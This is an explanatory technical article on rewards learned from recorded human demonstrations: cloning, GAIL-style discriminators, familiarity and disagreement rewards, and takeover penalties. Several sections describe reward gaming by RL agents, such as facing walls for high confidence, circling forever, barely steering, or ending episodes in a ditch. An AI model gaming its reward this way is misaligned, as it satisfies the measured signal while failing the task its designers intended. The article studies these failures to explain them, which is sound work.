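# Rewards learned from recorded human demonstrations: how they guide an agent after the teacher leaves, and how the agent can overfit to them

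## What the method is and why it is used

A reward learned from recorded human demonstrations is a training signal for an artificial agent, usually a robot or a game-playing program. A person performs a task while a computer logs each situation and the action the person took in it. Engineers use the log to fit a model that estimates how likely the person would be to take each possible action in a given situation. The agent then practises without the person. Each time it acts, it receives any reward from the task itself, plus a bonus that grows with the probability the model gives to that action. The demonstrations can therefore keep guiding the agent after the person leaves, but the model's mistakes also keep affecting it, and nobody is there to correct them.

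The method combines the older techniques of reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, and imitation learning, in which it copies examples. Each partly makes up for a weakness in the other.

### Reinforcement learning and rare rewards

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in steps. At step $t$ it is in a state $s_t$ (for a drone, perhaps its speed, its tilt and the current camera image). It takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a number, the reward $r_t$, and a new state. The agent's policy $\pi$ is the rule by which it acts: $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$. In the standard formulation, which Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, set out, a policy is as good as the rewards it collects over the long run. The sum of those rewards is the return:

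$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 received 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the current return. Most algorithms estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. They then shift the policy towards actions with a high $Q$.

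The task reward comes from the environment and measures success at the task. It is often easy to define but hard to obtain. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms to insert plugs, hang up objects and open a drawer. The reward only marked whether an attempt had succeeded, and each attempt was limited to 300 steps. Until the first success, every action has a return of zero, so the agent can't learn from the returns which actions are better. The first success can take many attempts. If a task needs ten correct actions in a row and a random agent has a one in five chance of getting each one right, it succeeds about once in ten million attempts.

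A few examples of success in the training data do not always solve this problem. SERL, an established robot-learning method, mixes demonstrations with the robot's own experience. Liu and colleagues gave it 20 demonstrations per task, and it failed all 50 plug-insertion tests after 8 minutes of training and all 50 clothes-hanger tests after 33 minutes. More training might have helped, but Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that each attempt on real hardware uses up time, equipment and energy, often needs a person to supervise or reset the scene, and may damage something if it fails.

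### Copying a teacher, and how copies drift

The person whose actions the computer logs is the teacher, and the logged pairs of state and action are the demonstrations. The simplest use for them is behavioural cloning, which needs no reward at all. It treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem with states as inputs and the teacher's actions as the correct outputs. For an action that is a number, such as a steering angle, training picks the policy parameters $\theta$ that minimise the squared differences

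$$\sum_t \lVert \pi_\theta(s_t) - a_t \rVert^2 .$$

In *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Goecks (2020) had a non-expert steer a simulated drone past obstacles for about 20 minutes, or 12,000 time steps. Goecks then trained a cloned policy, a network that maps the drone's depth images to the person's roll commands.

A cloned policy's own actions affect which states it meets next. Suppose it picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the teacher visited. If it stayed among such states, it would make about $T\epsilon$ mistakes over a task of $T$ steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, report a much weaker guarantee. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the clone's total cost can exceed the teacher's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. The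 extra factor of $T$ arises because a mistake at any of the $T$ steps may put the clone in a state unlike any in the recordings. Low training error doesn't guarantee correct actions there, so the clone can go wrong at every remaining step. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, $T\epsilon$ is 0.1 mistakes, while the bound on the extra cost is 10. This bound is a worst case, though Ross and colleagues note that some problems do show the quadratic growth.

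Experiments in two video games show how a clone, an agent trained to copy a teacher's actions, can drift into situations the teacher never demonstrated. In a kart-racing game, a person steered around a track floating in space. Training the clone on more of the person's laps didn't make it fall off less often, because the laps were so similar that it didn't learn to recover from errors. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against obstacles, a position that never appeared in the demonstrations.

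The theoretical results for behavior cloning are worse for robots, because their actions are continuous. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that error grows at most quadratically with the length of the task when actions are discrete. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs a family of control problems, all with stable dynamics and smooth teachers, in which the errors of any learner limited to simple smooth policies grow exponentially with the length of the task. More complex policy classes avoid this growth in those problems, so the result is a warning about simple policies and does not prove that cloning must fail.

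In DAgger, the remedy Ross and colleagues proposed, the clone runs, the teacher gives the right action for each state the clone reached, and the clone is trained again with these answers added to the data. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method against compounding errors. However, DAgger needs a teacher who remains available to label new states. It also doesn't remove a second limit of copying. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that demonstrations are often imperfect and that a perfect copy reproduces the imperfections.

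### The three stages

Rewards learned from demonstrations are meant for cases where the teacher will not keep answering questions and the agent should, if possible, outperform the teacher.

1. The teacher performs the task, and a computer records the demonstrations.
2. Engineers train a predictor on the demonstrations and then freeze it, so that its parameters no longer change. Given a state and an action, the frozen predictor returns its confidence: the probability, or some other score, that this is the action the teacher would take.
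3. The agent practises alone. At each step it receives

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \lambda \, r_t^{\text{sur}},$$

where $r^{\text{sur}}$, the surrogate reward, is computed from the predictor's confidence in the action the agent has just taken, and $\lambda$, the surrogate weight, sets how much it counts.

At $\lambda = 0$, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. At any higher value, the agent can learn from the surrogate reward before its first success. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the surrogate reward equals the confidence, an action with confidence 0.9 immediately receives 0.09 and one with confidence 0.2 receives 0.02, even if the task reward stays at zero for the whole attempt.

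The agent also has an advantage over a clone in that it practises in the states its own actions lead to. Because the return includes the later consequences of each action, the agent can learn to recover from a bad position if the task reward makes that worthwhile. The predictor, however, is still trained only on the teacher's states, so its confidence anywhere else is an extrapolation.

Human-Agent Transfer is an early example. In 2011 Taylor, Suay and Chernova, in *Using Human Demonstrations to Improve Reinforcement Learning*, tried it on Keepaway, a simulated robot soccer game in which three players keep the ball from two opponents. A person played 20 rounds from the keyboard in less than three minutes. A rule-learning program condensed the record into four if-then rules for when to hold the ball and when to pass it. The agents then learned on their own, with the time the ball stayed in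 play as their task reward. The variant that most resembles a surrogate reward, Value Bonus, made an agent follow the rules for its first 100 rounds and added a constant 10 to its estimate $Q(s,a)$ for whichever action the rules picked. The bonus was the same however reliable the rule was.

Agents without demonstrations needed 13.5 simulated hours to reach an average of 14 seconds per round, and agents with the value bonus needed 10.1. After 30 hours, the agents without demonstrations averaged 14.3 seconds and those with the bonus averaged 15.1, a difference that was not statistically significant over ten runs. These results are evidence that this variant speeds up learning, but hardly any evidence that it produces a better final player. Every group of agents, including the one without demonstrations, finished above the teacher's average, so by then the bonus was rewarding agents for resembling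 a weaker player.

Goecks's drone system, CyberSteer, comes closer to the modern form. A neural network trained on the 20 minutes of human flying scored each action as the drone practised, and the drone used that score as its reward. Unlike in the three stages, the drone received no task reward, and the design let the human take over when the behaviour looked inadequate, give a new demonstration and update the network.

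### Why the teacher leaves

A person who stays throughout training can do more than any recording. But Liu and colleagues note that operators get tired, react at uneven speeds and cost money for every hour of training, and that their constant presence becomes impractical as tasks get harder and training gets longer. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured this burden in *UniIntervene++* by running HIL-SERL, a system in which an operator corrects the robot while it learns, on five manipulation tasks. The human intervention rate averaged 54%, and for folding a towel it was 77%. Recording demonstrations can take much less of a person's time, such as three minutes at a keyboard or twenty at the controls of a drone.

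Liu and colleagues' own method, AutoSERL, uses geometric rules rather than a learned reward to steer the arm back towards a single recorded trajectory. Like a learned reward, it replaces a constantly present operator with a short recording, but reports disagree on how well this works. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, with no random variation in the set-ups, AutoSERL reached perfect success at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. When Lin and colleagues ran it as a baseline for their own system, it averaged 74% success against HIL-SERL's 84%. The tasks differed, and researchers have little incentive to tune a rival's method, so neither result settles how much a robot's performance drops without an operator.

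### Two relatives

Some systems learn a model of a person's approval from the person's ratings of what the agent did. TAMER is the best-known, and *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues) describes one that turns continuous feedback into dense rewards. A predictor is instead trained on what the teacher did.

In Confidence-Based Autonomy, by contrast, the agent uses confidence to decide when to ask for help, not as a reward. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2009) let the agent act on its own when its confidence exceeds a threshold and have it stop and request a demonstration otherwise, so the teacher has to remain available. They also require the current state to lie within three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations from some demonstrated state. They explain that this second condition is needed because, when the data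 form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers are most confident inside that region, far from every demonstration. The distance check detects this and the agent asks for help. With a frozen predictor and no teacher, an agent that enters the empty region receives the full bonus.

### Two kinds of overfitting

The donut points to a distinction that is easy to lose, because the word "overfitting" covers both sides of it.

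A predictor can learn patterns that are in the recordings only by accident. For example, if a teacher flew a drone only in the late afternoon, when every obstacle cast its shadow to the left, the predictor may learn to base its steering on the shadows. The usual test is to hold back some demonstrations and check whether the predictor does as well on them as on the rest. Taylor and colleagues tested their four soccer rules this way, and the rules matched the person's choices in held-back data more than 87% of the time. This kind of test can't detect an accidental pattern that all the recordings share, because the held-back ones have it too.

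An agent can also exploit the predictor's errors. Suppose the predictor has learned the teacher's flying correctly but gives a confidence of 0.98 to "straight ahead" whenever the camera shows a blank wall. An agent that discovers this can collect a high surrogate reward by facing walls. Held-back demonstrations will not reveal the problem, since the teacher never flew at walls, and improving the predictor's accuracy on the teacher's states may not remove it. This is overfitting to the surrogate reward, and its symptom is that the surrogate reward keeps rising while success at the task, or agreement with what the teacher would do, stalls or falls. It can happen even when the predictor is trained well, because the training data come from the states the teacher visited rather than those the agent visits.

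### KL divergence

One common way to restrain an agent is to charge it for moving away from a reference policy, often the cloned one. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one state $s$, an agent's policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\rho$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \rho) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \, \ln \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\rho(a|s)} .$$

Suppose that in some state the reference policy goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. If the agent's probabilities are the same, every logarithm is zero, so the divergence is zero. If the agent chooses each action with probability 0.5, the divergence is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51. If it goes left with probability 0.1 and right with probability 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76. Swapping the two policies in the formula changes the result, which in the 0.5 case becomes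 about 0.37. If the agent sometimes takes an action to which the reference gives probability zero, the divergence is infinite.

A KL penalty subtracts from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the agent's policy and a reference policy. This limits how differently the agent acts from the reference policy in each state it reaches, but it doesn't directly limit which states the agent reaches. In states far from the demonstrations, the reference policy is itself a guess.

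## Turning recorded actions into a reward

A frozen predictor returns a number for each action, but engineers must still choose how to train it and which formula turns its number into a reward. The reward for a typical step is positive under some formulas and negative under others, and some predictors stop being useful once their training stops. Most of the formulas can be illustrated with a drone that has four commands: left, right, climb and descend. At one step it takes an action with confidence 0.9, and at a later step one with confidence 0.1.

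### CyberSteer

Goecks built the drone system CyberSteer in two versions, one around a classifier and the other around a cloned policy. Both learned from the 12,000-step recording described earlier. The drone flew through AirSim, Microsoft's flight simulator, at a constant height and forward speed, so roll was the only command. The depth images measured 36 by 64 pixels. (The dissertation gives the recording's length as about 20 minutes, but at the stated rate of 20 actions per second it lasts only 10.)

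The classifier version estimates the probability $p$ that a pair of state and action came from the person. A classifier needs counterexamples, so Goecks let the drone fly on random commands while a person stood ready to take over before it damaged itself. The person's pairs carried the label $y = 1$ and the random ones $y = 0$. Training minimised the binary cross-entropy

$$-\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big],$$

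which is small when $p$ is close to the label. The reward is

$$r^{\text{sur}} = r_{\max}\,(2p - 1),$$

a straight line from $-r_{\max}$ to $r_{\max}$. With $r_{\max} = 1$, the action with confidence 0.9 earns 0.8 and the one with confidence 0.1 earns −0.8. The weak point is the counterexamples. Random commands make a drone jitter, and a network can separate jitter from human flying without picking up anything about obstacles, so a smooth flight into a wall may score as human.

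In the cloning version, a network trained to copy the person runs alongside the agent. At each step the reward depends on the distance between the network's roll command $a_{\text{BC}}$ and the agent's command $a$:

$$r^{\text{sur}} = r_{\max}\,\big(1 - \sqrt{(a_{\text{BC}} - a)^2}\,\big).$$

Commands range from −1 to 1. An agent earns $r_{\max}$ for matching the network's command exactly and $-r_{\max}$ for differing from it by 2, the largest possible distance. (Goecks prints the formula with an extra minus sign, which contradicts the bounds given beside it.) If the network's command is 0.3, an agent that rolls by 0.5 earns $0.8\,r_{\max}$ and one that rolls by −0.7 earns 0. This reward can favor a bad action where the person had two good options. Suppose the person passed a pillar on the left in half of the recordings and on the right in the other half. A network that outputs a single number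 will tend towards the average, which is straight ahead, and the reward is then highest for flying into the pillar.

Goecks ran 500 episodes of about 30 seconds each and compared both versions with the same learning algorithm trained on a hand-written reward, the fraction of the course that the drone had covered. All three completed similar amounts of the task. The cloning version earned far more reward than the others, by "seven orders of magnitude" in one passage of the dissertation and sevenfold in another, but each system had a different reward, so that gap is little evidence of better flying. Both versions also got worse after the first 100 episodes, and Goecks left the cause for later work. The similar task completion is the useful result, because it means that a short recording by a non-expert could replace a hand-written reward. It is weaker evidence about frozen predictors, since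 Goecks did not freeze the networks.

### Log-probabilities

A cloned policy can also output a probability for every action, and then it can represent both ways around the pillar. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations,

$$-\sum_t \ln \pi_{\text{BC}}(a_t|s_t),$$

and the reward for the agent's action is $\ln \pi_{\text{BC}}(a|s)$. Goecks sketches the reasoning behind it: a person who demonstrates a task is implicitly maximising some reward, and the log-probability of the person's actions can stand in for that reward. Logarithms also add up conveniently. If the drone takes three actions with confidences 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the probability that the teacher would have made all three choices in those states is 0.081. The three rewards, −0.105, −0.105 and −2.303, sum to −2.513, which is the logarithm of 0.081.

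With a finite set of actions, this reward is never positive and has no lower limit. An action with a confidence of one in a million gets a penalty of 13.8, as much as 131 actions with confidence 0.9 combined, and an action with zero confidence gets an infinite penalty. The largest penalties therefore depend on very small probabilities, which a network usually estimates least reliably. Engineers can limit the penalty by setting a minimum confidence. A minimum of 0.01 caps it at 4.6 per step.

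Continuous actions bring a different problem, because the policy returns a probability density, which can exceed 1. Suppose the policy is a bell curve around the teacher's usual steering angle with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its density at the centre is about 4, so the reward for a perfect match, the natural log of that density, is about 1.4. If an engineer rescales the steering command so that the same curve has a standard deviation of 1, the reward for identical behaviour becomes negative, at about −0.9.

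Subtracting the logarithm of the probability that a uniform random choice would assign to each action removes this dependence on units. For the drone with four commands, the reward becomes $\ln(p/0.25)$, which a later section derives. The action with confidence 0.9 now earns 1.28, and the one with 0.1 earns −0.92. Every step earns 1.39 more than under the plain logarithm, and the reward is zero at a confidence of 0.25. Both forms need only the demonstrations, so engineers can freeze the predictor when the teacher leaves.

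### A classifier that trains against the agent

CyberSteer's classifier compares the person with random flying. Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, compares the teacher with the agent. Its classifier, the discriminator, receives pairs from the demonstrations and pairs from the agent's own practice, and it outputs $D(s,a)$, the estimated probability that a pair is the teacher's. Training adjusts it to raise

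$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{teacher}}[\ln D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\ln(1 - D(s,a))],$$

while the agent learns to earn a reward computed from $D$. As the agent comes to resemble the teacher, the discriminator has to find subtler differences.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) compared four of the ways to compute that reward in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study that trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks. GAIL's original form is $-\ln(1-D)$, and an alternative is $\ln D$. Two variants, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) and FAIRL, use the logit, $h = \ln D - \ln(1-D)$, and $-h\,e^{h}$ respectively. The table gives the reward for the drone's two actions under each formula, with 0.9 and 0.1 as values of $p$ in the upper rows and of $D$ in the lower rows.

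| Reward | At 0.9 | At 0.1 | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $2p - 1$ | 0.80 | −0.80 | −1 to 1 |
| Log-probability, $\ln p$ | −0.11 | −2.30 | no lower limit, up to 0 |
| Log-ratio to uniform, $\ln(p/0.25)$ | 1.28 | −0.92 | no lower limit, up to 1.39 |
| GAIL, $-\ln(1-D)$ | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0 upwards, no upper limit |
| $\ln D$ | −0.11 | −2.30 | no lower limit, up to 0 |
| AIRL, the logit | 2.20 | −2.20 | no limits |
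| FAIRL, $-h\,e^{h}$ | −19.78 | 0.24 | no lower limit, up to 0.37 |

The signs affect how long an agent should keep an episode going, which the next section covers. The scales affect the choice of the surrogate weight $\lambda$. Over 100 steps at confidence 0.9, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and no discounting, the linear reward adds 8 to the total, GAIL's form adds 23, and the log-probability subtracts about 1. If success at the task is worth 1, GAIL's form far outweighs it and the log-probability roughly cancels it. An engineer who changes the formula therefore has to choose $\lambda$ again.

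The two formulas are also most sensitive at opposite ends of the scale. When $p$ and $D$ rise from 0.9 to 0.99, $\ln p$ gains only 0.10 but $-\ln(1-D)$ gains 2.30. When they fall from 0.1 to 0.01, $\ln p$ loses 2.30 and $-\ln(1-D)$ loses only 0.10. The log-probability therefore mostly penalizes actions the teacher would hardly ever take, while GAIL's form mostly rewards actions that look unmistakably like the teacher's. As a result, an agent trained on GAIL's form gains a lot by finding actions that the discriminator is wrongly certain are the teacher's.

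In FAIRL's row, the action that resembles the teacher's gets the large penalty. The formula makes sense only as an average over the agent's behaviour. If $D$ compares the teacher with the current agent perfectly, that average equals minus the KL divergence of the teacher's behaviour from the agent's. Used as a fixed score for single actions, the formula would reward the agent for acting unlike the teacher. In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, FAIRL did much worse than the other three rewards, and they suspect the cause is the exponential term, which can become very large.

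Among the others, the logit did best with demonstrations from trained agents, and $-\ln(1-D)$ did best with demonstrations from people. Orsini and colleagues had human recordings for only two tasks, in which a simulated five-fingered hand opens a door or hammers a nail, so they draw no general rule from the result. They suggest that the human recordings favored $-\ln(1-D)$ because the agent couldn't match them exactly. The people had stopped whenever they judged the task done, while the agent's attempts always lasted 200 steps. With a perfect discriminator, the logit gives an infinite penalty for visiting any state that the teacher never visits, whereas GAIL's $-\ln(1-D)$ keeps the penalty finite.

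The human recordings were also easier to overfit. Discriminators trained on them worked better with fewer hidden units, lower learning rates and more regularisation (methods that stop a network from fitting its data too closely). Giving the discriminator only the states, without the person's actions, also helped on these tasks. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the agent had to make similar movements at a different speed, so the individual actions could not match. This is a problem for any reward built from recorded actions, and most of the other experiments in this section could not have revealed it because their teachers were trained agents.

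A discriminator must keep training for as long as its reward is in use. Suppose a manoeuvre makes up 3% of the teacher's pairs and 1% of the agent's. If the discriminator is trained on equal numbers of pairs from both, the best value of $D$ for the manoeuvre is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, and the logit gives a reward of 1.10. The agent then performs the manoeuvre more often. If the discriminator keeps training on the agent's new behaviour, the best $D$ falls to 0.5 and the reward to zero when the manoeuvre reaches 3% of the agent's pairs, and at 9% the reward is −1.10. A discriminator frozen at the start would keep giving 1.10 however often the agent repeated the manoeuvre.

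Freezing the discriminator at the end does not work either. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) points out that a fully trained discriminator returns 0.5 for both the teacher's pairs and the agent's. Every action then earns the same reward, which gives no guidance to an agent that starts to drift or to a new agent that starts from nothing. AIRL is meant to solve this by building the discriminator from a learned score and the agent's own action probabilities. At the optimum, the score equals the underlying reward up to a constant, so in principle an engineer can keep the score and discard the rest.

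The teacher does not need to be present while the agent practises, because the discriminator needs only the old recordings and the agent's new behaviour. However, the reward is not fixed, which makes it harder for the engineer to tell whether a rising score means better behaviour or a weaker discriminator.

### Matching a recorded pair

Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, studies a reward that needs no predictor. The agent earns 1 if its state and action appear together in the recordings and 0 if they do not:

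$$r^{\text{sur}}(s,a) = \mathbb{1}\{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}\},$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. There is no training loss, and the reward stays the same for as long as someone keeps the recordings.

Ciosek proves that maximising this reward reproduces the teacher's behaviour if the teacher always takes the same action in the same state. A large enough recording covers nearly all the state-action pairs that the teacher visits, so the teacher would earn close to 1 per step. An agent that maximises the reward must earn at least as much, and it earns 1 only when it takes the action the teacher would take in that state. Long runs of agreement lead the agent through the same states as the teacher, so it also earns nearly the same task reward, however that reward is defined.

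The amount that a few misses can cost depends on the mixing time $\tau$, roughly the number of steps after which the teacher's whereabouts no longer depend on where it started. If the agent earns $1 - \kappa$ per step from matching, and task rewards lie between 0 and 1, its task reward per step is at least

$$(1-\kappa)\,R_{\text{teacher}} - 4\tau\kappa .$$

If $\tau = 5$, the teacher earns 1 per step and the agent matches the teacher's action on 99% of steps, the agent is guaranteed only 0.79 per step. For 100 states, $\tau = 5$ and behaviour within 0.1 of the teacher's, the theorem requires a billion recorded steps. The proof shows that the approach is sound in principle, but it doesn't help decide how long to record a person.

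It is essential that the teacher always takes the same action in a given state. Suppose a person in some state went left nine times and right once. Both state-action pairs are in the recordings, so both earn a reward of 1, even if going right was a mistake. Ciosek shows that the problem extends to any fixed reward. There is always a best policy that never randomises, so one round of reinforcement learning on a fixed reward cannot guarantee a copy of a teacher who does.

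With continuous states the agent will practically never repeat a recorded pair exactly. Ciosek therefore uses the distance to the nearest recorded pair,

$$r^{\text{sur}}(s,a) = 1 - \min_{(s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} \lVert (s,a) - (s',a') \rVert^2 ,$$

and gives up the guarantee. In tests on four simulated walking and running robots, with trained agents as teachers, this reward was competitive with GAIL and took less than half the computing time, 99 minutes against 214 on one robot. During early training on that robot, the surrogate return and the true return rose together in nearly a straight line. The robots' states were short lists of positions and speeds, for which a plain distance is reasonable. For camera images it is much less so, since a change of lighting can move every pixel while the scene stays the same. Ciosek points to Random Expert Distillation for cases where the distance is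 impractical.

### Familiarity

Random Expert Distillation, which Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, introduced, estimates whether a pair resembles the recordings without measuring distances. It uses two neural networks. One, $f$, has random parameters that never change, so it turns each pair into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The other, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce those numbers, but only on the teacher's pairs. Training minimises the squared error

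$$L(s,a) = \lVert \hat f(s,a) - f(s,a) \rVert^2 .$$

On pairs like the teacher's the error is small, and elsewhere it is usually larger because $\hat f$ had no practice there. The reward is

$$r^{\text{sur}} = \exp(-\sigma L(s,a)),$$

which lies between 0 and 1. Engineers choose $\sigma$ so that most demonstrated pairs earn close to 1. With $\sigma = 10$, an error of 0.01 earns 0.90 and an error of 0.23 earns 0.10.

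The networks train only on demonstrations, so they can then be frozen. However, a small error doesn't prove that a pair is familiar, because the two networks can agree by accident. Wang and colleagues suggest averaging over several random networks to make such accidents rarer. They also concede that, with unlimited data, a teacher who sometimes takes every possible action would make every pair familiar and the reward flat. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports the opposite problem, that performance suffers when demonstrations are scarce.

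An agent that starts far from the teacher can't tell in practice which of two bad actions is better, because both earn almost no reward. With $\sigma = 10$, an error of 2 earns about two billionths, and an error of 3 earns even less. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2025) adds a second predictor that learns from the agent's own pairs, and subtracts a small reward when a pair resembles those the predictor has already learned. This pushes the agent out of its early habits, but part of the reward then has to keep training alongside the agent, as in GAIL.

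Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning, or DRIL, measures familiarity with several cloned policies. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, tested it on a simulated racing car that sees the track from above. They trained five clones by minimising the squared error on different random resamples of the same demonstrations. Such clones tend to agree in states like the recorded ones and to differ elsewhere. If $\Sigma(s)$ is the covariance matrix of the five proposed actions, the disagreement about the agent's action $a$ is

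$$u(s,a) = a^{\top}\Sigma(s)\,a .$$

The reward is 1 if $u$ is at or below a threshold and −1 otherwise. The threshold is the 98th percentile of $u$ on the demonstrations, so about 2% of the teacher's pairs would earn −1.

An agent can exploit this version of the formula by keeping its actions small. Suppose the clones' steering commands have a variance of 0.04 and the threshold is 0.01. A full turn of the wheel gives $u = 0.04$ and earns −1, but a turn one tenth as large gives $u = 0.0004$ and earns 1. An agent that does not steer, accelerate or brake has $u = 0$ and earns 1 in every state, however much the clones disagree.

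In the car experiments, the disagreement reward helped at first and then stopped helping. With 20 demonstrations from one of the two teachers, a cloned policy averaged 437 points. Training on the reward raised this to 802, close to the teacher's 897, but the score had fallen to 218 by the end of training. Petrazzini and Antonelo found the peak by tracking the true task score, which an engineer with only the surrogate reward would not have. With another type of policy, whose commands always stay within the permitted range, the reward stayed near 1 for most steps even when the car drove badly or left the track. Larger ensembles and altered versions of the reward did not stop the decline. The exact figures may not carry over, because each setting had a single training run and the teachers were trained models, but the score fell from its peak with both types of policy.

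Arulkumaran and Lillrank compared several of these designs on four simulated robots, with an equal tuning budget for each. Random Expert Distillation and DRIL beat plain cloning on only one robot, Walker2D. On HalfCheetah, cloning scored 509, Random Expert Distillation −1,374 and DRIL −1,416. Freezing the reward doesn't explain these results, because GAIL and AIRL, which keep updating theirs, also lost to cloning on every robot except Walker2D. The best of the newer methods, GMMIL, rewards a state-action pair for its average similarity to the teacher's pairs minus its average similarity to the agent's. Arulkumaran and Lillrank class this reward as fixed because the similarity formula never changes, but it depends on the agent's recent pairs, so it can't be computed from the demonstrations alone.

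The reinforcement learning was probably part of the problem. On Walker2D, even an agent trained on the true reward averaged 536, about half the score of the demonstrations. Ciosek used a different learning algorithm and different demonstrations on the same four kinds of robot, and found that GAIL worked well with 16 recorded episodes. A poor result for one of these rewards may therefore be due to the algorithm that learned from it.

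### Takeovers as data

Demonstrations record what a teacher did but contain few examples of what the teacher would have stopped. Takeovers, when an operator seizes control from a practising robot, supply such examples. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) use takeovers to train a robot arm to insert pegs, fit a vent lid and route cables. The arm starts from a frozen cloned policy, and a second network learns corrections to its actions. The operator's actions during a takeover serve as targets for those corrections, and the timing of the takeover changes the reward for the steps just before it.

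If the robot's last step before a takeover is step $t$, the reward for the step $i$ places earlier becomes

$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - \lambda_{\text{int}}\,\rho^{\,i}, \qquad i = 0, 1, 2,$$

with $\lambda_{\text{int}} = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.6$. The last step loses 0.05, the one before it 0.03 and the one before that 0.018. The penalty shrinks because it is less certain that an earlier step contributed to the problem. At seven steps per second, the three steps cover less than half a second, so a mistake that took longer to show goes unpunished. Only the first two takeovers in an episode count, which limits the total penalty to about 0.2, against a reward of 10 for success and −2 for failure.

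The penalties are small but seem to matter. On the easier peg task, the full system reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalties, it reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help from the operator. Removing the training on the operator's actions lowered success much further, to 20%. Iavorskaia and colleagues made this comparison on only one task, so the size of the effect on other tasks is unknown.

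Res-HIL does not train a predictor on the takeovers, so new mistakes bring no new penalties after the operator leaves, although the penalties stored with past steps remain in the training data. An engineer could train a classifier on the logs to estimate the probability of a takeover at each step, then use that probability as a penalty once the operator has gone. The labels would need care, because a step without a takeover may mean that the operator approved or was just slow to react.

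## How the added reward changes the best course of action

Engineers usually add a surrogate reward to speed up learning, but it can also change which policy earns the highest total reward. If the surrogate reward is large enough, that policy is no longer the one that does best at the task, even when the predictor makes no mistakes and the agent has unlimited time to practise.

### Two routes to a goal

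Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for reaching its goal and loses 1 for every step, with no discounting. The teacher always took a route of 6 steps, and the predictor gives each of those steps a confidence of 0.9. There is also a shortcut of 3 steps, which the teacher never used and to which the predictor gives a confidence of 0.1 per step. On the task reward alone the shortcut wins, 7 to 4. With a bonus of $\lambda$ times the confidence, the totals are

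$$\text{teacher's route: } 10 - 6 + 6(0.9\lambda) = 4 + 5.4\lambda,$$
$$\text{shortcut: } 10 - 3 + 3(0.1\lambda) = 7 + 0.3\lambda .$$

The teacher's route becomes better than the shortcut when $5.1\lambda$ exceeds 3, which requires a $\lambda$ above about 0.59. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores are 7.15 for the shortcut and 6.7 for the teacher's route. At $\lambda = 0.7$, they are 7.21 and 7.78.

The teacher's route scores higher partly because its steps resemble the demonstrations and partly because it is longer. Even if the predictor also gave the shortcut a confidence of 0.9, the longer route would score higher when $\lambda$ is above 1.11, because the bonus for each extra step would then exceed the step penalty. Loops become attractive for the same reason. If the robot can join teacher-like steps into a circle, perhaps around a block that the teacher often passed, each step adds $0.9\lambda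 - 1$ to its total reward. This is positive when $\lambda$ is above 1.11, so circling forever earns more than any route that ends. At $\lambda = 1.2$, a hundred laps of 4 steps earn 32, more than three times the value of the goal.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an early experiment with a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

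A bonus of $\lambda \ln p$ removes the loops, since no step can earn a positive amount, but it creates the opposite problem. Suppose the robot has strayed into unfamiliar streets where the predictor gives every action a confidence of 0.1. The goal is six steps away. The robot can also end the episode in one step by driving into a ditch, which earns nothing. The logarithm of 0.1 is about −2.30, so the totals are

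$$\text{six steps to the goal: } 4 - 13.82\lambda, \qquad \text{ditch: } -1 - 2.30\lambda .$$

Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.43, the ditch is the better choice. The robot could still follow the route and gain 4 from the task, but the total penalty for unfamiliar steps would outweigh that gain.

### Long and short episodes

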